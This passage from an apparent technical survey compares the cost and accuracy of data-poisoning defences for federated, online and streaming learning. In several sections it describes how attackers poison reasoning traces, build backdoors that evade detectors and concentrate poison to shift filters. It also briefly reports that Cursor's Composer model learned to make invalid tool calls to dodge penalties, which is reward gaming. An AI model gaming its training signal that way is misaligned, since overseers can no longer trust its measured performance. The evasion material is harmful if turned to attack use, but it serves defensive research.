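The researchers timed the replies in software, confirmed some of the times with a stopwatch, and found little difference between morning, noon and evening. The table lists GPT-4's average reply times and how long each window takes to fill at the dataset's sampling rate.

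| Dataset | Readings per window | Time to fill | Zero-shot reply | One-shot reply | Few-shot reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MotionSense | 100 | 2 s | 25 s | 25 s | 21 s |
| HHAR | 100 | 0.5–2 s | 25 s | 23 s | 13 s |
| WISDM | 500 | 25 s | 24 s | 22 s | 12 s |

On MotionSense, a window takes two seconds to fill and a few-shot reply takes another 21, so the reply arrives 23 seconds after the first reading in the window. Because a new window is ready every two seconds, the device needs at least 11 requests in progress at once to keep up. On WISDM, one request at a time is enough because the reply arrives before the next window is full, but the delay from the first reading is 37 seconds. Longer windows are also more likely to contain two activities, in which case no single label is right.

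The paper estimates that total latency grows in proportion to

(N/W) × (1 + c_p + t_p + c_r)

where N is the number of readings, W the number per window, c_p and c_r the numbers of characters in the prompt and the reply, and t_p the model's processing time for one window. This describes the total time to process a stream one window at a time, and it appears to favour long windows. It omits the time a window takes to fill, and it does not show that a longer window also makes the prompt longer.

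Most of the latency seems to come from generating the reply. GPT-4's replies averaged between 1,700 and 3,121 characters, and latency was always about seven or eight milliseconds per character. Few-shot prompts were faster, despite being longer, because they led to shorter replies. At that rate, a reply containing only a verdict and an activity would take well under a second to generate, but the model might be less accurate without writing out its reasoning. The researchers left limits on reply length for future work.

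A remote check also sends raw movement data to another company, which defeats much of the purpose of keeping data on the device in federated learning.

### Fast classifiers with slow setup

The researchers compared GPT-4 with three conventional classifiers, each trained on 245,490 labelled readings per dataset. A classifier can check a label by predicting the activity and comparing its prediction with the label. The times in the table below are for MotionSense, and the last two columns show how often each method recovered the right label.

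| Method | Setup | Checking 100 readings | Right label, MotionSense | Right label, WISDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-nearest neighbours | 11,010 s | 0.01–0.02 s | 100% | 63% |
| LSTM | 1,713 s | 0.01–0.02 s | 83% | 80% |
| TinyBERT | 500 s | 0.02 s | 59% | 62% |
| GPT-4, few-shot | none | 21 s | 100% | 100% |

An LSTM is a neural network for sequences, and TinyBERT is a small language model with 14.5 million parameters. Setup took over 500,000 times as long as checking 100 readings for k-nearest neighbours, and about 25,000 times as long for TinyBERT. As with spectral filtering, reporting only the setup time or only the checking time would be misleading.

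Three hours is a surprisingly long setup time for k-nearest neighbours, which hardly trains at all. It stores the labelled examples and gives each new example the most common label among the k stored examples most similar to it. The researchers tested each of 15 values of k on five splits of the data, and these 75 runs probably took nearly all the time. A defender who already had a suitable k could skip them. The stored readings would take up only about 12 megabytes at four bytes per number, which is small enough for a phone.

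Even with the search included, k-nearest neighbours soon takes less total time than GPT-4. Its setup takes 11,010 seconds, as long as GPT-4 takes to give 524 few-shot replies one after another. Those replies would cover about 17 minutes of MotionSense recording. However, k-nearest neighbours needs a large set of trusted labels, while the few-shot prompt needs only 18 examples.

On MotionSense and HHAR, k-nearest neighbours matched GPT-4's perfect score, although the paper concludes that GPT-4 outperformed the conventional methods on every dataset. The k-nearest neighbours score may be too high. Sensor readings taken 20 milliseconds apart are nearly identical, so the task is very easy if the test readings come from the same recordings as the training data.

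### A reasoning model as a judge of text

Wrong activity labels contradict the sensor data, so a language model can look for the contradiction. Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tried a subtler poison in *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated*. Each of their training examples contains a question, a chain of reasoning and an answer. The attacker changes only the reasoning, inserting a false claim that the problem is equivalent to a different one and then solving that one.

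As a possible defence, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in early 2025, checked each example for logical inconsistencies. Each row of the table covers 210 examples.

| Data | Flagged | Total time | Time per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 43.9% | 3.20 h | 55 s |
| Poisoned arithmetic problems | 98.6% | 1.67 h | 29 s |
| Poisoned interval problems | 63.8% | 3.35 h | 57 s |
| Poisoned subsequence problems | 66.8% | 2.47 h | 42 s |

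The model flagged so much clean data because ordinary reasoning also contains mistakes and detours. Such examples can still be useful for training.

In the largest attacks, the training set had 1,000 clean examples and 210 poisoned ones. At the rates for interval problems, the filter would remove 439 clean examples and 134 poisoned ones, lowering the poisoned share only from 17% to 12%. When Foerster and colleagues trained models on data with 11% to 13% poisoned arithmetic problems, the false link still diverted the reasoning in 31% to 58% of tests. It changed the final answer in only 5% to 12% of tests, because the models often returned to the original problem when they wrote the answer.

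They also had DeepSeek-R1 group its objections by cause, hoping that the poison would form a recognisable group. But the groups had names such as "incorrect calculations or conclusions", so a defender who did not already know the attack would have had trouble telling which were malicious.

Calls took about 45 seconds on average, so checking all 1,210 examples in sequence would take about 15 hours. For a fixed dataset, running 1,000 calls in parallel would check a million examples in about 12.5 hours, although the defender would still have to pay for every call. A feed of 200 examples a second would need about 9,000 calls in progress at all times, unless a faster filter chose which examples to send, and each example sent would still wait about 45 seconds.

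Language models might perform better as judges than these results show. Foerster and colleagues were mainly studying the attack, and they note that better prompts or a better-tuned model could improve detection. Newer models may also be faster and produce fewer false positives.

Some filters for image-text pairs, such as VDC, use pretrained vision-language models to look for mismatches between the image and the text. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *TraceGuard* that stealthy attacks can keep each pair plausible. Their own filter looks for patterns across the whole dataset, such as the same phrase appearing with very different images. A model that checks one pair at a time cannot detect these patterns, however fast it is. Against 19 attack set-ups, the *TraceGuard* filter removed 98.4% of the poisoned pairs on average and 5.4% of the clean ones. However, it cannot assess the first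 example to arrive, because it needs the rest of the dataset for comparison.

### What a phone can process in each window

Programs that don't defend against poisoning can still give some idea of what a small device could do on its own. Boutet, Frindel and colleagues (2020) measured one such program, *DySan*, on a Xiaomi Redmi Note 7, a phone with 3 GB of memory. DySan sanitizes motion data for privacy, altering the readings so that a fitness service can still recognise the user's activity but cannot easily infer their gender.

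The phone processes 2.5-second windows, each overlapping the previous one by half, so a new window is ready every 1.25 seconds. For each window, it can try several versions of the sanitizing network and keep the best result. Two more small networks score how well each version hides gender and preserves activity.

| Versions tried | Time per window | Share of the 1.25 s available |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 ms | 1.5% |
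| 20 | 366 ms | 29% |
| 36 | 658 ms | 53% |

Even with all 36 versions, the phone finished its computation in just over a quarter of the time it took to fill the next window. After an hour, the battery had lost one percentage point more than it did without DySan. This suggests that DySan's energy use is modest, though the figure is imprecise because phones usually report charge in whole percentages.

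A poisoning detector built from similar small networks should also fit. The noise-based detector of Lin and colleagues needs four forward passes per example, which would probably take tens of milliseconds with a network of this size. The detector may not be accurate on motion data, because Lin and colleagues tested it on images.

Boutet and colleagues also trained the 36 versions beforehand on a computing farm, so the phone did none of the main training. A detector that must learn from the client's own suspect data would need to train on the phone or send the data elsewhere, and DySan's timings don't include either step.

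### Memory and energy on small boards

Language models need much more computing power. *Malware Detection at the Edge with Lightweight LLMs* (2025) gives approximate times for classifying one example of network traffic on a Jetson Nano, a small computer with a GPU, and on a Raspberry Pi 3, which is cheaper and slower.

| Model | Memory | Jetson GPU | Jetson processor | Raspberry Pi 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
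| TinyT5 | 400 MB | 12 ms | 60 ms | 2 s |
| TinyBERT | 380 MB | 30 ms | 150 ms | 5 s |
| DistilBERT | 600 MB | 150 ms | 750 ms | 24 s |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 5,500 MB | 3 s | 15 s | 400 s |

The Jetson's CPU takes exactly five times as long as its GPU in every row, so some of these figures may be estimates. Llama's memory use is also a problem because the model needs 5.5 GB, and *Lightweight Multi-Scale Anomaly Detection for Resource-Constrained Edge Devices* (2026) lists the Jetson Nano with only 4 GB. Llama would have to keep part of its data in much slower storage.

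TinyBERT's laboratory timings carry over poorly to small devices. In the wearable-sensor study, it checked 100 readings in 0.02 seconds, but on a Raspberry Pi 3 it needs five seconds for one example of network traffic. The hardware does not explain the whole gap, because the inputs also differ.

Gradient-based detectors would take about three times as long. For a client with 136 examples, as in the main *ProtegoFed* tests, computing TinyBERT gradients would take about 12 seconds on the Jetson's GPU and 34 minutes on the Raspberry Pi. These detectors would also need more memory than the table shows.

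The Jetson Nano draws 5 to 10 watts. At 10 watts, TinyBERT uses about 0.3 joules per example and Llama about 30. Checking 5,000 examples would take 0.4 watt-hours with TinyBERT and 42 with Llama. A typical phone battery holds about 15 watt-hours.

A lower power setting can use more energy, because the device may take much longer to finish. *CucumberVision at the Edge* (2026) measured this with a program that estimates the size of cucumbers from images. On a Jetson Orin Nano, the 7-watt setting used 73% more energy per cucumber than the 15-watt setting. A Raspberry Pi 4, an older board, used 2.5 times as much energy as the Jetson at similar accuracy.

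*The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks* measured the energy used by a poisoning defence, but on desktop computers. The defence, Deep Partition Aggregation, divides the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each, and takes a vote among their predictions, so each poisoned example can influence only one vote. It does not look for poisoned examples.

Splitting the training data into 500 parts instead of 15 made the defence use over 200 watt-hours more energy, enough to fully charge a typical phone more than 13 times. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was above 80% with 15 parts but about 50% with 500, because each of the 500 models had only 100 images to learn from. Using more parts made the targeted attack less successful. The amount of poison had no clear effect on energy use, since the defence does the same work on clean and poisoned data.

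## Evidence from data streams and continuous feeds

A check that only multiplies and adds a few hundred numbers per example can run in real time even on a Raspberry Pi. Such simple checks suit a model that learns from each example as it arrives, and their accuracy is the baseline that slower detectors need to beat.

### Four filters for online learning

Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019), in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, studied how well such checks protect a logistic regression classifier. The classifier computes θ·x, where x is an example's list of features and θ is the model's list of weights, and the sign of the result decides between two classes. It takes one small training step after each example:

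θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇ℓ(θₜ, xₜ, yₜ)

Here yₜ is the label (+1 or −1), ℓ is the model's error on the example, and η sets the size of the step. A filter inspects each example first, and the model skips the step if the example fails. The study covers four filters:

- The norm filter accepts an example if ‖x‖ ≤ R, so it rejects only unusually large inputs.
- The labelling oracle applies the same limit, but the attacker can supply only the input, and an annotator adds the label.
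- The distance-to-centroid filter applies the limit and also requires ‖x − μ_y‖ ≤ τ, where μ_y is the average of the class named by the label.
- The Slab filter applies the limit and requires |(μ₊ − μ₋)·(x − μ_y)| ≤ τ, so it measures distance only along the line between the two class averages.

Each filter except the labelling oracle computes one or two vector products per example. With 784 features, that takes at most about 1,600 multiply-adds, twice as many as the classifier needs for a prediction. A processor that performs 100 billion multiply-adds a second would finish in under 20 nanoseconds. The filters also process each example as it arrives, whereas the single-pass algorithms for robust averages may need millions of examples before they produce an estimate.

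The defender computes the class averages from an initial set of clean data, so poisoned examples cannot shift them. Updating the averages from the stream to follow drift would give the attacker some influence over them again.

### Easy and hard regimes

In logistic regression, every step adds a multiple of yx to the weights. To move the weights to a target θ*, an attacker therefore needs examples that pass the filter and whose yx points towards θ*.

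Wang and colleagues call a filter's regime easy if a simple attack can succeed quickly. The number of poisoned examples needed to get within a distance ε of the target then grows only with log(1/ε), so getting ten times closer takes a fixed number of extra examples. In the hard regime, the attacker cannot reach the target with any number of examples. In intermediate cases, the attack may be anything from impossible to quick.

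The norm filter is always in the easy regime for attackers because it accepts short vectors in every direction. Lowering its norm limit R slows the attack but also rejects clean data. If the Slab filter's threshold τ is small enough, every example it accepts moves the weights in the correct direction along the line between the class averages, so no sequence of accepted examples can reverse the classifier.

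Wang and colleagues tested all the defences except the labelling oracle on four datasets, with an attacker who knew the filter. When the attacker added 80 to 200 poisoned examples to the end of a clean stream, the Slab filter stayed in the hard regime even at thresholds that kept 70–80% of clean examples.

In a more realistic test, poisoned examples took up a random 10% of the positions in the stream, and the attacker could not see future data. The Slab filter was again the most effective on every dataset. Across the filters, error was usually lowest when the threshold kept 70% or 90% of clean examples, which is a false positive rate of 30% or 10%. Most of the slower detectors had lower false positive rates on fixed datasets. A system that receives 200 examples a second may be able to lose 20 to 60 of them, but a phone that collects a few examples a day probably cannot lose the same share.

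Poisoning can also do more damage when the task is harder to learn. Wang and colleagues prove this with two artificial tasks, both using the norm filter and one poisoned example for every ten clean ones. If each example has a single feature that determines its label, the attacker cannot cause errors on more than 10% of clean examples. If there are 10,000 features and each clean example provides information about only one, the attacker can almost certainly cause errors on at least half of the first million clean examples. Each feature appears in only about 100 of those examples, so the model unlearns the poison slowly. A filter that discards too much clean data can therefore help the attacker by slowing learning.

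These results apply to a binary classifier and an attacker who wants to cause general errors. Wang and colleagues leave neural networks and backdoors to future work.

### Damage delayed until one batch

Some operators save computation by monitoring the model's accuracy instead of inspecting the data. *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) shows how an attacker can get around this. The attacker first makes small changes to a long series of batches. These changes barely affect accuracy, but they gradually make the model vulnerable to one particular later batch. A single update on that batch then does great damage, too quickly for monitoring to prevent it.

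The attack depends on the order of the data, so an attacker can use it on a stream but not on a fixed dataset that the defender shuffles. Pang and colleagues simulated it with CIFAR-10 photographs in batches of 100.

| Simulation | Preparation | Final batch | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated | none | poisoned | 83.4% | 72.1% |
| Federated | 1,000 updates | clean | 82.1% | 27.7% |
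| Online | none | poisoned | 83.4% | 80.5% |
| Online | up to about two passes | poisoned | 81.3% | 69.4% |

The federated figures are more dramatic because the attacker altered the model updates directly. In the online simulation, the attacker could alter only the images, which is the kind of attack that data sanitization addresses.

 In that simulation, the preparation also stopped early if accuracy fell below about 80%.

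In the default setup, the attacker altered every image in the preparatory batches, which few real attackers could do. When the attacker altered only 10% of the images, the final batch lowered accuracy by two to six percentage points.

In the worst federated case, the final batch was clean, so a filter inspecting it would find nothing to reject. The defender has to detect the attack earlier, during the preparation. At 200 images a second, 1,000 batches of 100 images would take about eight minutes to arrive, and the final batch would take half a second.

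Pang and colleagues tested four anomaly detectors and gradient clipping. The detectors compare an image's features with those of stored clean images or with a model of them. Preparatory images were harder for them to distinguish from clean data than ordinary poison was. Gradient clipping, which caps the size of each update, worked better when the cap was tight. In the federated case above, accuracy after the final batch was 27.7% with a loose cap, 69.5% with a cap a tenth as large, and 81.0% with a cap a hundredth as large. Clipping takes very little computation, but a tight cap also slows learning from clean data.

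### Comparing the current model with an old one

Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery*, looked for a signal in the model's history. An attacker of this kind designs each poisoned image to affect the current model, so an older version of the model may respond to it quite differently. The score for an image x is

D(f(x; θ_old), f(x; θ_now))

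where f gives the model's class probabilities and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. Clean images also score above zero, because the model has changed since the old version, but poisoned ones tend to score higher.

The defence corrects suspicious images instead of discarding them. If an image's score is above a threshold, the defence changes the pixels in small steps that reduce the model's error, stopping when the score falls below the threshold or it reaches the step limit. The model then trains on the changed image. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10, with times for a batch of 100 images on RTX 3090 GPUs.

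| Defence | Time per batch | Accuracy after the attack | Accuracy after clean data only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 ms | 50.4% | 84.4% |
| Gradient clipping | 25 ms | 75.1% | 86.2% |
| Correcting every image | 374 ms | 75.3% | 77.2% |
| Correcting suspicious images | 324 ms | 77.3% | 84.7% |

Zhu and colleagues' method took 13 times as long as clipping and improved accuracy by only 2.2 percentage points, though they describe it as slightly slower than the other methods. One GPU could process about 309 images a second with it, compared with almost 4,000 with clipping. The GPU could keep up with a feed of 200 images a second, but it would be busy 65% of the time.

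On a dataset of house numbers, the method took only 69 milliseconds per batch, probably because fewer images needed correction. It outperformed clipping by half a percentage point. Clipping looks like the better first choice for most operators.

This attack was also faster and less subtle than the one with 1,000 preparatory updates. On CIFAR-10, it needed only one to three preparatory batches, and accuracy had already fallen from 86.3% to between 75.7% and 81.2% when it reached the final batch. The results are therefore weaker evidence about slow attacks that hardly affect accuracy.

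The age of the old model also matters. With a network called VGG-11, clean images scored higher on average than poisoned ones at five of the six shortest intervals Zhu and colleagues tested, which ran up to 24 passes over the data. Poisoned images scored much higher once the old model was at least 28 passes behind. An operator would need to keep an old checkpoint and test whether it was old enough.

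### Voting by time slice

Security researchers encountered poisoned feeds well before deep learning became common. An anomaly sensor for network traffic learns what normal packets look like and raises an alarm for packets that differ. If the training traffic contains an attack, the sensor learns to treat that attack as normal.

In 2008, Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues, in *Casting out Demons*, proposed a remedy based on the observation that most attacks last only a short time:

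1. Divide 300 hours of traffic into slices of three hours, and train a small "micro-model" on each.
2. Test every packet from the next 100 hours with all 100 micro-models.
3. Give packet j the score (1/W) Σᵢ wᵢLᵢⱼ, where Lᵢⱼ is 1 if micro-model i considers the packet abnormal and 0 otherwise, wᵢ is that model's voting weight, and W is the sum of the weights.
4. Discard packets that score above a threshold V, and train the final sensor on the rest.

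An attack confined to a few hours can corrupt only a few micro-models, and the others outvote them. The researchers tested the method on real traffic to three university hosts, using two existing sensors, Anagram and Payl.

| Sensor | Host | Attacks detected, uncleaned | Attacks detected, cleaned | False positives, uncleaned | False positives, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anagram | www1 | 0% | 100% | 0.07% | 0.10% |
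| Anagram | www | 0% | 100% | 0.01% | 0.34% |
| Anagram | lists | 0% | 100% | 0.04% | 0.10% |
| Payl | www1 | 0% | 76.8% | 0.84% | 6.64% |
| Payl | www | 40% | 61% | 6.02% | 10.43% |
| Payl | lists | 64.2% | 86.5% | 64.14% | 2.40% |

These rates measure the accuracy of the final sensor, not of the vote that cleaned its training data. When trained on uncleaned data, Anagram learned the attacks as normal traffic and missed all of them. The www1 test traffic had about 775,000 packets, 99 of which belonged to attacks, so even a false positive rate of 0.10% means about 775 false alarms.

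The defender spends most of the setup time waiting for data. Collecting 400 hours of traffic takes almost 17 days, and using fewer micro-models raised the false positive rate. The defender doesn't have to store the first 300 hours of traffic, because the micro-models are much smaller.

Cretu and colleagues also estimated the delay if the sensor sent suspicious packets to a heavily monitored copy of the server for a second check. One such copy was 44 times slower than the normal server. If 0.1% of packets go there, the average delay rises by 4.3%, but at Payl's rate of 10.43% it becomes 5.5 times as long. These are averages across all packets, and each diverted packet takes 44 times as long as usual.

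A patient attacker can defeat the vote. With equal weights and a threshold of 35%, an attack can survive if it appears in at least 65 of the 100 slices. When Cretu and colleagues put the same attack packet into every slice and into the data for the final sensor, detection fell from 100% to between 29% and 38%. They proposed that sites share models of abnormal traffic, so that a site under constant attack could use models from others. ProtegoFed's global centre serves a similar purpose for federated clients.

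Traffic also changes over time, so a sensor needs new thresholds and training data. *Adaptive Anomaly Detection via Self-Calibration and Dynamic Updating*, a follow-up paper by Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues, studied how to automate this maintenance, which had often required an expert.

### Filtering a malware feed

Antivirus companies have one of the busiest feeds of untrusted training data. *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines* (Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz, 2026) cites an estimate of 560,000 new malware samples a day, or about 6.5 a second. A sanitizer that checks one sample at a time could keep up if it took less than 154 milliseconds per sample.

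In the simulation, the attacker disguises malware by adding harmless components from ordinary programs, hoping the company will label it benign and train on it. The filter has three classifiers that examine a file's byte distribution, its text and libraries, and its structure. The company accepts a sample for training only if all three agree on its label.

Against heavily disguised malware, the filter stopped 95.6% of poisoned samples and kept 84.5% of clean data. The structural classifier alone stopped 94.2% of poisoned samples, while the other two classifiers stopped 25.0% and 18.4%. Adding them stopped only another 1.4% of poisoned samples. They probably caused much of the clean data loss, since the byte-distribution classifier wrongly flagged 17.6% of benign files in a separate test. An operator might do better with the structural classifier alone.

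If all 560,000 daily samples were clean, the filter would hold back 15.5% of them, or about 87,000. Reviewing those at one minute each would take over 1,400 hours of work a day.

Without the filter, the heavy disguise also did little harm, lowering the malware detector's recall from 94.7% to 93.1%. A much lighter disguise lowered it to 86.0%, with poison making up only 2.85% of the data. Dolejš and colleagues report that the structural classifier detects the lighter changes well too, but the 95.6% figure is for the heavy disguise.

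Resetting the detector's threshold on trusted data might restore much of the recall lost in the light attack. After that attack, the threshold for calling a file malicious had risen from 0.60 to 0.79, and the false positive rate also fell, from 3.2% to 0.9%. The AUC stayed at about 0.992, so the detector could still rank malicious files above benign ones.

The study covers one round of poisoning with a subset of 12,500 files and includes no timings. Classifiers of this type usually run quickly, so extracting features from the files may take longer than scoring them.

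### Drift alarms are poor poison detectors

Stream-learning software often includes a drift detector, which raises an alarm when the model's errors change in a way that suggests the data have changed. *Online AutoML* tested whether these alarms also reveal poisoning, using network traffic from Internet-of-Things devices and five learners that update with each new example.

The drift detector's alarms rarely coincided with poisoned examples. In one test with random noise added to 40% of the examples, only one of its 24 alarms did. In the label-flipping tests, none did. Several learners also triggered 13 alarms on unpoisoned data.

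The study's defence was adversarial training, which adds a copy of the data altered in the same way as the attack. This does not remove any poison, and it roughly doubles the number of training examples. In the label-flipping tests, adversarial training did serious harm when there was no attack.

| Learner | No poison, undefended | No poison, defended | All labels flipped, undefended | All labels flipped, defended |
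|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding Tree | 94.2% | 5.8% | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| Leveraging Bagging | 89.8% | 42.9% | 5.8% | 54.3% |
| Streaming Random Patches | 93.6% | 11.2% | 5.5% | 90.6% |
| Hoeffding Adaptive Tree | 94.2% | 94.2% | 5.8% | 70.3% |
| Adaptive Random Forest | 94.2% | 12.3% | 5.8% | 5.8% |

The accuracy figures suggest that some of these learners had learned almost nothing. If 94.2% of examples belong to one class, a model that always predicts that class has an accuracy of 94.2% and a weighted average precision of about 88.8%. Three of the undefended learners had exactly these scores on clean data. A model that always predicted the other class would have an accuracy of 5.8%.

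The defence's best result, 90.6% accuracy with every label flipped, may occur because the defence flips the attacker's labels back to the correct ones. That would not help against an attacker who flips only a few labels. At a flip rate of 40%, the same learner was 15.3% accurate with the defence and 28.6% without it.

### Cleaning before each retraining

An operator who retrains at intervals may have time for a method that reads the data several times. *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (Masakuna, Yacine and colleagues, 2026) presents *Bopeto*, which cleans training data for detectors of fraud, network attacks and similar anomalies. The operator does not need to know how much of the data is contaminated to use it.

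Bopeto trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses each example and then tries to reconstruct it, for just ten passes over the data. After each pass, it measures the cosine similarity between the example and its reconstruction. If δᵢ⁽ᵗ⁾ is the change in similarity for example i at pass t, and δ̄ᵢ is the average change over all T passes, the score is the standard deviation of the changes:

σᵢ = √[(1/T) Σₜ (δᵢ⁽ᵗ⁾ − δ̄ᵢ)²]

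Reconstructions of anomalies tend to change less predictably during early training. Bopeto uses an isolation forest to separate unusual scores from the rest and discards the examples that have them.

Cleaning took about 10 minutes per dataset on average, which adds about a quarter to the roughly 40 minutes needed to train the anomaly detectors. For a dataset of 200,000 examples, that would be three milliseconds per example. The running time is O(TNph + nₜN log N) for N examples with p features, h hidden layers in the autoencoder and nₜ iterations of the final step, so it grows only slightly faster than the amount of data.

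Bopeto kept at least 90% of normal examples, and the detectors' F1 scores improved by 11.2% on average. It had trouble when more than about 23% of the data was contaminated, and it removed some examples even from clean datasets. Masakuna and colleagues contaminated the data with ordinary anomalies, such as recorded network attacks. Examples designed by an attacker to mislead training might have less obvious scores.

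The method needs the whole dataset before it can score any example, so it does not suit a model that learns from each batch as it arrives. An operator could perhaps save all ten versions of the autoencoder and run each new example through them, which would take ten forward passes per example. But the scores might not be comparable, because the autoencoder would not have trained on the new examples.

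### Retraining every few hours

Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, gives a practical example of the time available for sanitizing training data. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and learns from whether users accept its suggestions. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, reports that in September 2025 it took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next training step. The model handled over 400 million requests a day, or about 25 million in 1.5 hours.

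Suppose the company trained on one request in a hundred and allowed ten minutes of each cycle for sanitization. It would have to check 250,000 examples in that time. GradSentry takes 29 milliseconds per example on short questions, so one GPU would need about two hours, and 13 GPUs could finish within the ten minutes.

Composer, Cursor's coding assistant, has a longer cycle. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) reports that a new version is released as often as every five hours. Each cycle collects billions of tokens from user interactions, converts users' responses into a training signal, updates the model and tests it before release. Screening a million examples at 29 milliseconds each would take about eight hours on one GPU, or just under half an hour on 17. Screening would probably take longer in practice, because coding sessions are much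 longer than the questions in the GradSentry tests.

This kind of training works best on data from the current version of the model, which limits how long the company can hold data back to check it.

Testing each version before release helps defend against accumulative poisoning, but not against backdoors. If the new version's accuracy suddenly collapsed, users would still have the old one. The operator might also have to discard several earlier versions, since the preparatory phase could already have made them fragile.

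Composer's history also shows that a filter can affect what a model learns. Jackson and colleagues at first discarded examples in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as a broken command to read a file. The model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because doing so avoided a penalty. The company fixed this by keeping those examples and counting them as failures. No attacker was involved, but a sanitization filter could create the same incentive if the model's own behaviour determined which examples the filter removed.

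### Simulated streams and real ones

In simulations, researchers can count every poisoned example that a filter misses and test several filters on the same stream. They can also find weaknesses that an operator would not want to discover in practice, such as the damage from a clean final batch. But most of the streams in these studies are fixed datasets that researchers feed to the model in sequence.

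Such a stream has no busy periods because each batch arrives only when the computer is ready for it. A slow filter therefore lengthens the experiment but never creates a queue, and the 324 milliseconds per batch that Zhu and colleagues measured include no waiting time.

With Composer, feedback on a suggested edit arrives within an hour, and Jackson and colleagues expect longer tasks to delay it by several hours. A filter that compares an example with its label cannot start until that feedback arrives.

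Simulated attackers often have more power than real ones. The attacker simulated by Pang and colleagues could see the current model and alter every preparatory batch. On a service with 400 million requests a day, an attacker would have to send 40 million of them to control even 10%. But a real attacker might be more patient and could spread an attack over months, while the longest simulated attacks lasted a few thousand updates.

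Recorded traffic can provide some of the missing evidence. Cretu and colleagues added known worms to real network traffic, and the sensors trained on cleaned data detected all of them. Replaying such traffic at its original speed would also show how long the queue gets during busy periods.

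## Tests against attackers who know the filter

Most of the attackers in the tests above did not try to avoid detection. An attacker who knows how a filter scores examples can search for poison that gets a normal score and still does damage, so a filter's accuracy against ordinary attacks may be a poor guide to its accuracy against such an attacker.

### Five filters and an informed attacker

Koh and colleagues tested five filters, each of which discards the most suspicious 5% of every class. Two were the centroid and Slab filters from the online-learning tests, which measure distance from the class average. The other three work as follows:

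- The loss filter trains a model on all the data, including the poison, and measures the model's error on each example.
- The SVD filter finds the few directions that account for most of the data and measures how far an example lies outside them.
- The nearest-neighbour filter measures the distance to the fifth-nearest example.

The model was a linear support vector machine, which separates two classes with a flat boundary. The attacker could add 3% poisoned examples and knew the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure. Koh and colleagues ran each of the five filters separately and counted an attack as successful only if it significantly raised the test error against all of them.

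| Dataset | Training examples | Poisoned examples added | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron (spam) | 4,137 | 124 | 3% | 24% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 25,000 | 750 | 12% | 29% |
| Dogs and fish | 1,800 | 54 | 1% | 8% |
| Digits, 1 or 7 | 13,007 | 390 | 0.7% | little change |

Koh and colleagues also tried older attacks that were not designed to evade filters, and the filters stopped all of them. A test limited to those attacks would have made all five filters look reliable.

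Simple filters can sometimes be enough, as they are on the digits dataset. Steinhardt and colleagues had already proved that, with the centroid and Slab filters in place, no attack using so little poison can raise the error much on this dataset, whose two classes are very easy to separate.

### How poison shifts the filter

The defender fits these filters to clean and poisoned data together, so the poison can change what counts as normal. An attacker can evade the nearest-neighbour filter especially easily by placing several poisoned examples close together. Each then has near neighbours and looks normal, however far the group is from the clean data. Concentrated poison also tends to shift the SVD filter's main directions and the loss filter's model towards the poisoned examples.

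Koh and colleagues prove that concentrating the poison need not weaken the attack. Copies of two distinct examples, one per class, can have the same effect as any larger set for this kind of model, under mild conditions on the filter. Removing duplicates would not help much, because the attacker can make each copy slightly different.

Class averages are much harder to shift with 3% poison than with 30%. On Enron, with 3% poison, an attack that accounted for the shift did only a few percentage points better than one that ignored it. On the digits, with 30% poison, the attack that ignored the shift increased error by 1.1 percentage points, while the one that accounted for it increased error by 7.5.

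The nearest-neighbour filter was both slower and weaker than the centroid filter. Each Enron email is a list of 5,116 word counts, so measuring every email's distance from its class average, as the centroid filter does, takes about 21 million multiply-adds. Comparing every pair of emails for the nearest-neighbour filter takes about 44 billion, roughly 2,000 times as many. Yet Koh and colleagues found that the nearest-neighbour and SVD filters hardly constrained the attacker. The centroid filter was essential, because without a limit on distance an attacker can change the model arbitrarily. The Slab filter reduced the damage by a few percentage points, as did the loss filter on Enron.

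### Backdoors that do not form a separate group

Spectral signatures and similar detectors assume that backdoored examples form a separate group in a network's features. *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) presents attacks designed to break this assumption. Broadly, the attacker keeps the correct labels on some of the images that contain a trigger, and makes the triggers in the training data weaker and more varied. The network then has to combine the trigger with the ordinary content of the image, so poisoned and clean images end up with similar features.

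They tested four detectors on CIFAR-10 with 150 mislabelled images, or 0.3% of the data. All four first train a network on the suspect data. SCAn then tests statistically whether a class contains two groups, while SPECTRE uses robust statistics to estimate what clean data look like, then searches for outliers. The first four columns show recall. A blended trigger is a faint picture laid over the whole image, and a patch covers a small part of it.

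| Detector | BadNets | Blended | Adaptive blended | Adaptive patch | Clean data lost, ordinary attacks | Clean data lost, adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 98.0% | 53.8% | 13.3% | 10.0% | 4.2–4.4% | 4.5% |
| Activation clustering | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0–7.1% | 0% |
| SCAn | 99.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0–3.5% | 0–1.2% |
| SPECTRE | 100% | 96.4% | 6.9% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.5% |

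SPECTRE is the most elaborate of the four and was clearly the best against ordinary attacks. But it removed no poison in the adaptive patch attack, where the attack success rate was 94.8% with the filter and 97.5% without it.

Spectral signatures did slightly better on that attack, mainly because they discard more data. With 150 poisoned images, the method removes 225 images from each class. A random selection of that size would include about 4% of the poison, so catching 10% is a weak result.

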